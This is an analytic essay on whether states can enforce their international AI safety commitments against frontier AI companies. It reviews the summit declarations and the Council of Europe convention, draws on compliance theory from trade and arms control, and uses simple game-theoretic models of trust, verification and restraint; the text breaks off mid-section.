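# Enforcement capacity and international trust in AI safety commitments

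## What states have promised on AI safety and who must carry it out

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a state, or by companies with a state's backing, to limit dangerous AI development or use. Governments began making such promises to one another in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The commitments that matter most for safety concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Governments fear that such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that its developers could lose control of it.

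Companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all of these models. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI out of public view and largely free of regulation. A government that promises other countries safe AI is therefore making a promise about how companies will behave, and must find a way to make them comply.

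### Three kinds of commitment

Existing commitments fall into company pledges that governments back, political declarations by the governments themselves, and treaty law.

| Commitment | Date | Parties | Main promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (company pledge) | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20; Britain and South Korea as sponsors | Assess severe risks and withhold any model whose risks stay too high | Voluntary |
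| Bletchley Declaration (political) | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Identify frontier risks together and build national policies | None |
| Seoul Declaration (political) | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Cooperate further on AI safety | None |
| Paris statement (political) | 11 February 2025 | Dozens of countries, without the US and Britain | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | None |
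| New Delhi Declaration (political) | 19 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Widen access to AI and its benefits | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (treaty) | 5 September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on its parties, once in force |

The company pledges, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), have the most specific wording. Each company promises to assess its frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. It also promises to publish a safety framework that describes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company chooses the thresholds, with input from its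 home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why.

There is no penalty for breaking any of these commitments. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasized the range of signatories, which included Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. But some of the experts it quoted regarded the pledges as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published later by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, listed four more signatories and found that twelve companies had published a framework.

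*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the earliest of the political declarations and the most direct about danger. In it, governments including those of the United States and China recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved only to study the risks together, build policies at home, support a research network and meet again, and none undertook to pass a statute. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of these models, and accepted that each country's approach might differ with its circumstances and laws.

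Leaders of ten countries and the EU, this time without China, built on that text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). According to the British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries at Seoul also aimed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. The Paris summit covered a wider subject, and DW (2025) reported that two of the leading participants, the United States and Britain, declined to sign the joint statement, while China supported it.

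Both returned at New Delhi, to a text with much weaker commitments. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. On security, the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared, optional collection of tools and benchmarks, but they did not promise to test frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the new company pledges from the summit cover usage data and evaluating models in more languages. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summit series as moving from existential risk at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. The list of countries more than tripled over the same period, and the two trends seem connected.

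Treaties can provide firmer commitments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. A state signals its intention by signing a treaty, but agrees to be bound only when it ratifies. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. China is not a signatory, and its 2026 agreement with the United States is a separate bilateral one. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe requires five ratifications before the convention can enter into force, including at least three from its own member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards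 those three.

Even in force, the convention would give governments considerable discretion over how they regulate companies. Under the text from the Council of Europe (2024), a party must apply the rules to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the rules and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty exempts national defence and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. The second exemption covers a frontier model for much of its development. Parties must require testing before first use, but only "where appropriate".

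Each party must report on its measures to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the treaty gives it no power to fine a party whose enforcement is weak. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, criticised the convention for lacking a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement. She is right about enforcement but a little harsh about reporting, since the treaty does require reports, though the parties have yet to agree on what a report must contain.

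The firmest promise about dangerous models is the companies' commitment to withhold them, but it has no legal force. The one instrument designed to be legally binding is vague about testing and barely covers models still in development.

### From the promise to the model

The promise that a country's developers will test dangerous models before release goes back to *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement made on the second day at Bletchley by ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies. China was not part of this smaller group. The governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models built in their countries, both before and after deployment. They also planned to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely. For a test to happen, the promise has to pass from a government through a statute,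 a regulator and a company to the model itself.

A promise on AI safety depends on continued support from the government that made it, and ministers and priorities change. The United States joined the Bletchley statement in 2023, but fifteen months later its vice president warned against "excessive regulation" in Paris. Foreign governments can see this support more clearly than anything else the promise depends on, because signatures and refusals are public. They will find it harder to tell when a government has broken its word, since the statement describes what governments "plan" to do and what is "appropriate".

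These commitments also depend on national law. At Bletchley governments agreed to see to testing "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks", so a company in a country with no law on the subject has no obligation under that wording. Where a law does exist, it may have gaps. Legislators may set the size at which a model counts as dangerous too high, exempt models that a company uses only in-house, or require a company to publish a testing plan but not to follow it. Lawyers abroad can find most of these gaps by reading the statute on the day it is published, but they cannot tell from the text whether anyone applies it.

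Carrying out these promises depends on regulators, who need to know what companies are doing and have some means of stopping them. Chatham House finds that agencies largely lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves, so they depend on what developers report or on access that developers choose to give. They also cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies, or compel full disclosure of training data or safety test results. To illustrate the gap in resources, Chatham House compares the £100 million that Britain first committed to its AI Safety Institute, over two years, with industry estimates of more than $500 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. This comparison overstates the problem because regulators do not have to build data centres to examine a model, though they do have to recruit from the same small pool of people as the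 companies.

A foreign government can usually look up a regulator's budget, staff numbers and announced penalties, but interpreting them is harder. A year without a fine may mean that every company tested its models properly, or that nobody checked whether they had.

A company has to let the test take place and let the result affect its decision to release. A firm under pressure from a rival may rush the test, skip it, or rewrite its safety framework so that the result no longer blocks a release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed an April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit. This was an early sign of trouble, though the evidence is second-hand, less than six months had passed since the summit, and a delay does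 not mean the developers had refused. Still, the British government had made testing by its institute a centrepiece of the summit and depended on the companies' cooperation to deliver it.

Under the Seoul pledges, a company may keep sensitive details from the public but should share them with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Zhipu would therefore share its details with the Chinese government, and OpenAI with the US government. Each government would see only what the other country's company makes public, unless someone decides to pass on more.

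The model is the last link in the chain. An honest company under a diligent regulator can still release a dangerous model, because the test may fail to find the danger. The signatories at Bletchley conceded that nobody fully understands what these models can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that even if inspectors could prove that a model scores below some threshold on a risk test, it would take a separate analysis to show that the threshold is relevant to the risk. Once a model is on sale, a foreign government can buy access and run its own tests, which is useful but too late to check a promise about what happens before release. Until then, it can see almost nothing. Foreign governments can see less at almost every step along the chain, and they see least of the model, where the danger lies.

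### Compliance, enforcement, verification and confidence

People who discuss these links often confuse four ideas. Suppose a company in country A is about to release a model, and country A has promised the government of country B that models will be tested.

Compliance means that the state and the companies under its jurisdiction act as the commitment requires. If the company releases the model only after running the test and finding the risk tolerable, that is compliance, even if A has no law requiring this and the company acted purely to protect its reputation.

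Enforcement is what A does to make companies follow the rule, such as when its regulator blocks a release because the company skipped the test. Enforcement capacity is the state's ability to do this, and it consists of legal powers, information, skilled staff, penalties and reach.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying. If inspectors from B examine the company's test records and repeat the test, they are verifying. They may find that A has broken its promise, but they have no power to stop the release. Baker and colleagues open with almost the same example, in which states might want to check that others evaluate the risks to international security before deploying powerful models widely.

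Here, "confidence" and "trust" both mean the probability that one state assigns to another's compliance. If officials in state B think it 70 per cent likely that state A's companies will test their next models as promised, B's confidence is 70 per cent. That estimate can be too high or too low. For example, A may be complying fully while B, unable to observe this, believes it is not.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

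If a foreign government doubts one link in the chain, what is the promise worth to it?

Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks each of the five links is 90 per cent likely to hold if the ones before it hold. Its confidence in the whole chain is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. If B then learns that A's regulator has hardly any staff and lowers its estimate for that link to 50 per cent, its confidence in the whole chain falls to about 33 per cent.

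That estimate of compliance is too low, because a company may test its models properly even with no regulator behind it. If B thinks there is an even chance of that whenever the chain fails, its confidence drops from about 80 per cent to 66, instead of from 59 to 33. How much a weak regulator matters to B therefore depends on what B thinks companies would do if left alone. The Seoul pledges are some evidence that they would test properly, though competition between them is evidence against it.

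What B stands to lose also matters. Baker and colleagues argue that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because a state that holds back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. They reason from incentives and the history of arms control, and do not measure how governments have responded to weak AI regulators. Their argument applies most strongly to the few states with frontier companies to restrain. A country without such companies gives up little by accepting A's promise and may welcome a commitment that A keeps two times out of three, but those odds could be far too low for a rival deciding whether to slow its own developers in return.

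## States that cannot comply and states that will not

A government may doubt another's promise because it suspects the other of planning to cheat, or because it thinks the other is sincere but unable to make its companies obey. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam called deliberate cheating "voluntary defection". He used "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator cannot keep a promise because ratification has failed at home, and thought that fear of it could prevent cooperation just as much as fear of cheating.

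### Promises that fail at home

Putnam pictured a leader bargaining at two tables, with foreign governments at one and legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other. A deal has to be acceptable at both. A country's "win-set" is his term for the deals its domestic players would accept. A smaller win-set raises the risk that a leader signs a deal he cannot deliver.

Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic step without which an agreement cannot take effect, whether or not anybody votes on it. Ratification fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. By this definition, it would also fail if an AI company refused to test its models and its government could not make it do so, although Putnam wrote mainly about diplomacy between heads of government and said little about regulators.

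His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Opponents in Congress had held up decontrol under three presidents, so whether Carter could deliver was a major issue throughout the talks. Germany and Japan nevertheless acted more than six months before Carter decided on decontrol, and nearly two years before the decision took effect. Carter could have taken the benefit and reneged, but he used his administrative powers to get round Congress. The three governments kept nearly all their pledges.

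A similar doubt did more damage in 1985–87. German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to cut the US budget deficit, however well-intentioned the president was, and Putnam calls this fear a key obstacle to economic coordination in those years. This is the closest of his examples to the problem with AI, because doubt about a partner's ability to deliver held up a deal. But he gives it only a sentence and does not test it against other explanations.

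Putnam also admitted that outsiders may struggle to tell voluntary from involuntary defection, since a negotiator who has chosen to cheat can pretend he was unable to comply. This matters because help may fix a state's inability to comply, but it does nothing if the state is unwilling.

### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They assume that states tend to comply because reweighing the pros and cons of every rule takes time and effort, governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and officials feel obliged to follow the law. They concede that nobody can prove either this assumption or its opposite statistically.

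"On Compliance", by Abram and Antonia Chayes, traces most apparent treaty violations to ambiguity, limited capacity and delay. World trade rules prohibited import quotas, for example, so American lawyers invented "voluntary" limits that Japanese steelmakers placed on their own exports, and it was unclear whether these broke the rules. Limited capacity hampered reporting under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the member states had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states can also struggle to enforce their own rules. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries controlled such exports. Delay can also look like cheating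 when a state is assessed early, because even a willing government may need years to change how an industry works.

AI commitments are vulnerable to all three problems. Their wording leaves much to judgments about what is "appropriate", regulators are short of technical staff, and a legislature may take longer to pass a law than a company takes to build its next model.

Scholars who hold this view, known as the management school, think punishment is usually the wrong remedy. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and transparency. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty can survive considerable non-compliance, just as a speed limit can when drivers exceed it by ten miles an hour. For example, in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile-defence treaty with the United States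 allowed such radars only on the country's periphery. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

The radar did not upset the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile-defence system. Chayes and Chayes expect parties to tolerate less noncompliance when they stake more on one another's conduct. If a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, a high rate of testing would be much less reassuring than a high rate of careful driving.

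Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, and with little enforcement, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. In their example, a school board member counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the under-rehearsed orchestras have switched to easier pieces. They argue that states similarly avoid treaties they expect to break.

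A "deep" treaty requires states to depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side knows that cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The argument rests on this pattern rather than on the exact figures, which depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent.

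They find the same pattern in real treaties. The SALT II arms agreement contained no penalties and would have let each superpower's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments both deepened their commitments and strengthened the penalties in the 1990s.

The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles fits less well, because it was deep and also had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues attribute such cases largely to the collapse of the Soviet political system. That explanation is a little weak for this treaty, which the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Downs and colleagues also acknowledge that new technology or ideas can reduce the temptation to cheat without any punishment.

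Both schools want transparency, but Downs and colleagues think detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Their argument applies more strongly to AI as commitments become more demanding. Publishing a safety framework requires little sacrifice from a company, and a government may only need to encourage it. The good record of compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that companies or governments would keep a deep commitment, such as withholding a finished model while a rival sells one.

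### Capacity and will in the data

EU law is a good test of the two schools because all member states are subject to the same rules and the European Commission records their violations. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient. Why Member States Do Not Comply with European Law*, analysed more than 6,300 violations to explain why some countries commit more than others. They drew on theories of enforcement, management and legitimacy, and found that enforcement and management together explained the violations best. Powerful member states were the most likely to break EU law, and small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Britain, then a member, had about as much political power as Italy, but it had a far more efficient bureaucracy and complied much better.

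Power is only a rough proxy for will. The finding suggests that states comply less when they can withstand pressure to comply, but it does not show what any government intended. The data also cover only violations that the Commission noticed and chose to pursue, and the Commission can more easily spot a missing statute than one that nobody applies.

Capacity also depends on more than the general quality of a state's administration. In the European Commission's records, the ten Central and Eastern European countries that joined the EU in the 2000s have complied better on average than the older members, although many of them have weaker bureaucracies. As candidates they had built the specific capacity to apply EU law, and after joining they had little power to resist it. A country with a mediocre civil service might likewise build a good AI regulator.

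Environmental evidence supports the management school less. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, yet statistical analyses show no positive effect of political capacity on compliance. Most of the parties are fairly rich, however, so their capacities may have differed too little to affect compliance.

Compliance also seems to depend on the subject of the rule. Finke's *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of a later book on EU law, describes a limited compliance problem in internal market regulation and more severe ones in sensitive areas. For instance, most member states did not comply with the EU's scheme to resettle migrants, which looks more like refusal than incapacity. A rule that restrains a country's leading AI companies during an international race would probably fall in a sensitive area, where evidence from routine market regulation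 is a poor guide.

### From weak enforcement to low confidence

The case for thinking that weak enforcement at home lowers confidence abroad rests on four premises:

1. An AI safety commitment binds companies as well as officials.
2. Companies gain from breaking it.
3. Only their home government can stop them.
4. Other governments can see that it cannot.

If all four premises are true, a foreign government should put less confidence in the promise, no matter how sincere it believes the other side is. How much less depends on the odds and the stakes, which a numerical model can make explicit. Each premise is open to challenge.

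Some agreements bind only officials. Chayes and Chayes cite the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, since only states test nuclear weapons and any state can refrain. They contrast it with a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide, whose real targets are power stations and drivers. Most AI commitments so far are arguably closer to the test ban, because governments have promised mainly to meet, study and cooperate, which they can do without a regulator. Even where a law is needed, Chayes and Chayes allow that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps.

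Governments could also confine an agreement to the AI they operate themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty, and leaves agents deployed by private actors for later. Such an agreement would avoid the need to enforce rules against companies, but it would not cover a private developer's decision to release a dangerous model, which is what other governments fear. The premise therefore holds for promises that companies will test or withhold their models, but not for promises to consult.

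Whether companies gain from breaking a commitment depends on what they must give up to keep it. A developer whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to test. It also gains nothing by breaking a rule that describes what it already does. Baker and colleagues reply that competition gives even well-meaning developers an incentive to neglect risks that fall mostly on other people. They cite reports from 2023 and 2024 that leading companies had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed products out and suppressed whistleblowers. These reports concern particular companies and do not establish how common such behaviour is, but they suggest that concern for reputation is sometimes too weak to prevent it.

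Foreign governments can restrain a company even when its home government does not, as the oil tanker industry shows. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success, because nobody could easily monitor a captain in mid-ocean. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and agreed that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, even if the ship's own government did nothing. Downs and colleagues report that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000 and that compliance became almost perfect. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a similar option for "middle powers", which could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards.

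Foreign governments can enforce rules by controlling access to their ports and markets, but this works less well for AI than for oil. A tanker has to enter port to earn money, and an inspector can see whether it has the required tanks. A company can train a frontier model and use it internally without entering any foreign market, and it could lose control of the model during that internal use. Foreign governments therefore have some power over what a company sells but much less over what it develops, and the home government is almost the only one that can stop development.

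The shakiest of the four assumptions is that other governments can see a regulator's weakness. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that many treaty organisations have no mandate to monitor compliance. In her account, who detects a violation depends partly on whether there are victims to notice it. People downwind of a power station may notice the smoke, but a skipped safety test has no victims until the model causes harm. Politics inside a foreign country can be just as hard to observe. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, formalised Putnam's metaphor of the two-level game and found that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences is crucial to explaining failed ratifications.

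A state can also comply with a treaty without other states being able to see that it does. When the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence, a legal unit checked each test against detailed internal rules meant to keep it within the missile-defence treaty. Chayes and Chayes describe the unit as conscientious, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. They doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

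The argument can still hold with a weaker last premise, that other governments only suspect the home government cannot enforce the rule. The German officials of 1985–87 could not know what Congress would do about the deficit, but their fear was enough. Such suspicions can be wrong in either direction. Foreign governments may give no credit to a competent regulator that works quietly, or may trust an impressive statute when the agency meant to enforce it has no staff. In the second case, weak enforcement does not lower foreign confidence, at least until something goes wrong.

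Most of the evidence for these steps comes from trade, arms control and pollution. There is some evidence about AI companies' incentives, but very little about how governments judge one another's AI regulators.

### Three hard cases

It is hardest to tell whether a state cannot comply or will not when its government keeps its regulator weak on purpose. The government then cannot stop a company from breaking the rules, but only because of its own earlier decision. Downs and colleagues describe something similar in trade, where political leaders know that a powerful industry may one day demand protection, but not when. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to deter constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to. Those penalties are between states, but a leader who expects to want leniency for a national AI company has the same reason to keep the regulator's fines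 small and its staff few.

Fishing offers a closer parallel. Downs and colleagues found that states often broke the agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions. The worst offenders were often developed states that had the capacity to monitor catches, despite the expense, but did not think it in their interest. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries' fleets were likely to ignore the rules.

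When a state deliberately keeps its enforcement weak, this is best treated as voluntary defection chosen in advance. Such intent is hard to prove, because a small budget may reflect a fiscal crisis or a sincere belief in light regulation. Offering help is one way to test it. When developing countries failed to report under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties and the treaty's secretariat worked hard to help them, with some success. A government that turns down free training for its inspectors, or cuts their numbers while its AI industry grows, is harder to excuse. Refusing help with AI enforcement is still not conclusive evidence, since a state may want to keep foreign experts away from its companies' secrets.

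Putnam's standard case of involuntary defection is a leader whose legislature blocks a promised law. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused. The negotiators were unable to keep their commitment because the legislators chose to block it. Putnam advises treating "the state" as a plural noun instead of thinking of it as a single person.

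How much blame the leader deserves depends on what he knew. Putnam notes that if everyone knew for certain what a legislature would accept, negotiators would never submit a deal it would reject. A president who promises an AI safety law he knows has no chance of passing is misleading his partners, even if he would gladly sign it. He may also exaggerate the opposition at home, because a negotiator who seems to have little room to compromise can get better terms. Technical assistance does not help in either case. Foreign governments can protect themselves by asking for promises the executive can carry out alone, as Carter eventually did with his promise on oil prices, or by holding back their own concessions until the law has passed.

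A strong state that enforces rules only when convenient cannot blame a lack of capacity. Downs and colleagues say that violations of the postwar trade rules came mainly from the demands of domestic interest groups, and that hardly anyone blamed them on limited capacity. The EU results point the same way, since the most powerful members were the most likely to break the law. A violation may even damage confidence more when the state has greater capacity to enforce. If a company in a weak state skips a safety test, its government may have been unable to stop it, but if the state is known to control its companies closely, other governments may reasonably conclude that the state gave permission.

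Observers who take selective enforcement to be a government's choice could still be mistaken, because local officials sometimes decide whom to spare against the central government's wishes, as in China. The most useful evidence about a selective enforcer is what it does when compliance would harm its own interests. Fines on foreign or unpopular firms are weak evidence of how it would treat a national champion that was about to overtake a rival.

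## How doubt about a partner's enforcement changes the case for restraint

Suppose countries A and B have each promised to hold back their most capable AI systems, and B is deciding whether to keep its promise. B does not know whether A's government is sincere, or whether it can control A's companies. A small game shows how much each doubt matters. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what governments would gain or lose.

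| Payoff to B | A complies | A's companies race |
|---|---|---|
| B restrains | 4 | 0 |
| B races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that A complies. If B restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and nothing otherwise, or 4p on average. If B races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, or 2 + p on average. Restraint is therefore better for B on average only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3.

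A must be both willing and able to comply, so p = w × c, where w is the chance that A's government means to comply and c is the chance that a willing government can hold its companies to the rule. Suppose B is fairly sure of A's good faith and puts w at 0.9. If c is 0.7, p is 0.63 and B should race, because restraint is worth 2.52 and racing 2.63. If c is 0.8, p is 0.72 and B should restrain, because restraint is worth 2.88 and racing 2.72. A modest improvement in A's regulator therefore changes B's decision, even though A's intentions are the same. If c is below 2/3, B should race even if it is certain of A's sincerity.

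*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyses a general version of this game, which it calls the security dilemma. Two states would both prefer peace, but each fears that the other is a type that always acts aggressively. Peace is possible only if each side's mistrust stays below a cutoff. For the payoffs above, their formula gives a cutoff of 1/3, which is equivalent to p above 2/3. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that trust must be mutual. If A thinks B's regulator is ineffective, A will race, and B will expect this and race too, however much it trusts A's regulator. Even when both sides' mistrust is below the cutoff, both may still race, because a government that expects the other to race does best to race as well.

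Near the threshold, small changes in the assumptions can also change the result. The game assumes that A's companies race whenever enforcement fails. If they restrained themselves in one in ten of those cases, p would rise from 0.63 to about 0.667 and B would be roughly indifferent. No government can estimate the reliability of a rival's regulator that precisely, so the game is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for deciding what B should do in a close case.

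### Detecting a breach in time

If B has a probability d of detecting a breach early enough to resume its own development and get 2 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4p + 2d(1 − p), and the threshold for p becomes (2 − 2d)/(3 − 2d). With no detection, the threshold is still 2/3. It falls to 1/2 at d = 0.5 and to 1/6 at d = 0.9.

Verification can thus make up for weak enforcement. When c was 0.7, B narrowly preferred to race, but a detection chance of about 15 per cent is enough to change that. If c is 0.5, the chance must be about 59 per cent. The 2025 report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* holds more generally that verification allows countries to coordinate despite substantial distrust.

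Detection helps only if it comes in time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. The time available for detection may also shrink during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. Its progress would slow as it got closer, because most of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances and it would have fewer left to absorb. If it waited a year before resuming, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months, because its stock of compute keeps growing while the capability gap stays the same. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a breach would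 therefore be fast enough at the start and too slow a year later. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements of real countries, but if compute grows during a pause, d will tend to fall unless monitoring improves.

The formula also assumes that B would rather race than keep waiting once it has caught A. Gan finds that this assumption can fail. In the scenario behind the model, a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would prefer to let the follower go ahead. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Verification may thus offer little protection to a government that fears a race more than it fears losing one.

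### What one breach reveals

When B catches a breach, it has to judge whether A was unwilling or unable to comply. Under Bayes' rule, B should weigh each explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how often it would produce a breach. If an unwilling government always breaches, and w = 0.9 and c = 0.7, then the chance that A is willing but fails is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the chance that A is unwilling is 0.1. B's belief in A's good intent should fall from 0.9 to 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73.

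If c is 0.95, a willing government would hardly ever fail. The two chances are then 0.045 and 0.1, and B's belief that its partner is honest falls to about 0.31. After a second breach, that belief is about 0.45 for the weak state and 0.02 for the strong one. Weak capacity therefore protects honest states from being judged cheats, but it also makes cheats harder to identify, since a state with a weak regulator can deliberately break the rule twice and B will still think it almost as likely as not to be honest.

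Even if the weak state has an excuse for its breach, B's estimate that the state will comply next time falls from 0.63 to 0.51, which is too low for restraint without verification. Helping A strengthen its regulator would raise that estimate and make any later breach much more informative.

The excuse also holds only if the weakness is not deliberate. If B suspects that A keeps its regulator weak on purpose, B should start with a lower w. At w = 0.6 and c = 0.7, a single breach lowers B's belief in A's good intent to 0.31, the same as for the capable state above.

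The assumption that unwilling governments always breach has the odd consequence that one act of compliance proves honesty. But a patient cheat would keep its promises while that was easy and break one when it mattered. So B should discount a clean record on easy promises, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom discounted good compliance with shallow treaties.

B may also be wrong that a breach occurred. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson) lists imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and "problems of control" among the uncertainties that complicate attempts to slow an arms race. Problems of control are the closest to weak enforcement, but the other two can have a similar effect on B's beliefs. If B's inspectors mistake one compliant year in ten for a breach, an alarm about the capable state lowers B's belief in its good intent to about 0.57 instead of 0.31. Poor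 monitoring therefore gives a cheating state some of the cover that a weak regulator would.

An agreement can also break down at times when both sides are honest. In *Dynamic Tariffs with Asymmetric Information*, Riezman models two countries that can protect their industries by hidden means, so each judges the other by the volume of imports. They can sustain low tariffs by threatening to raise them when imports look suspicious. But imports also vary by chance, so tariff wars break out periodically even though neither country has cheated. The countries have to carry out the threat anyway, because it would not deter cheating if they waived it whenever there was an innocent explanation.

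How long such an episode lasts may depend on who knows about it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated game in which one side sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. Two well-meaning states eventually learn to trust each other if each knows what the other perceived, but if perceptions are private, a single error can lead to permanent conflict, because the state that was misread sees only an unexplained hostile response. Andrew Kydd had concluded from a one-shot model that conflicts between well-meaning states would be a small proportion of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over time, even when errors are very rare. B therefore has a reason to tell A what its inspectors think they have found, even if that means giving up some secrecy.

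### Signals that a cheat would not send

B can also learn about A's intentions from what A will risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) examines costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state will take but that an untrustworthy one would lose too much by imitating. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

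The payoffs above illustrate this if we assume for now that enforcement is perfect. Suppose a cheat is a government that values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, and each side thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is honest. In a single round both would race, since 0.4 is below 2/3. Now suppose there is a preliminary round with smaller stakes, and honest governments restrain in the main round only if both sides restrained in the preliminary one.

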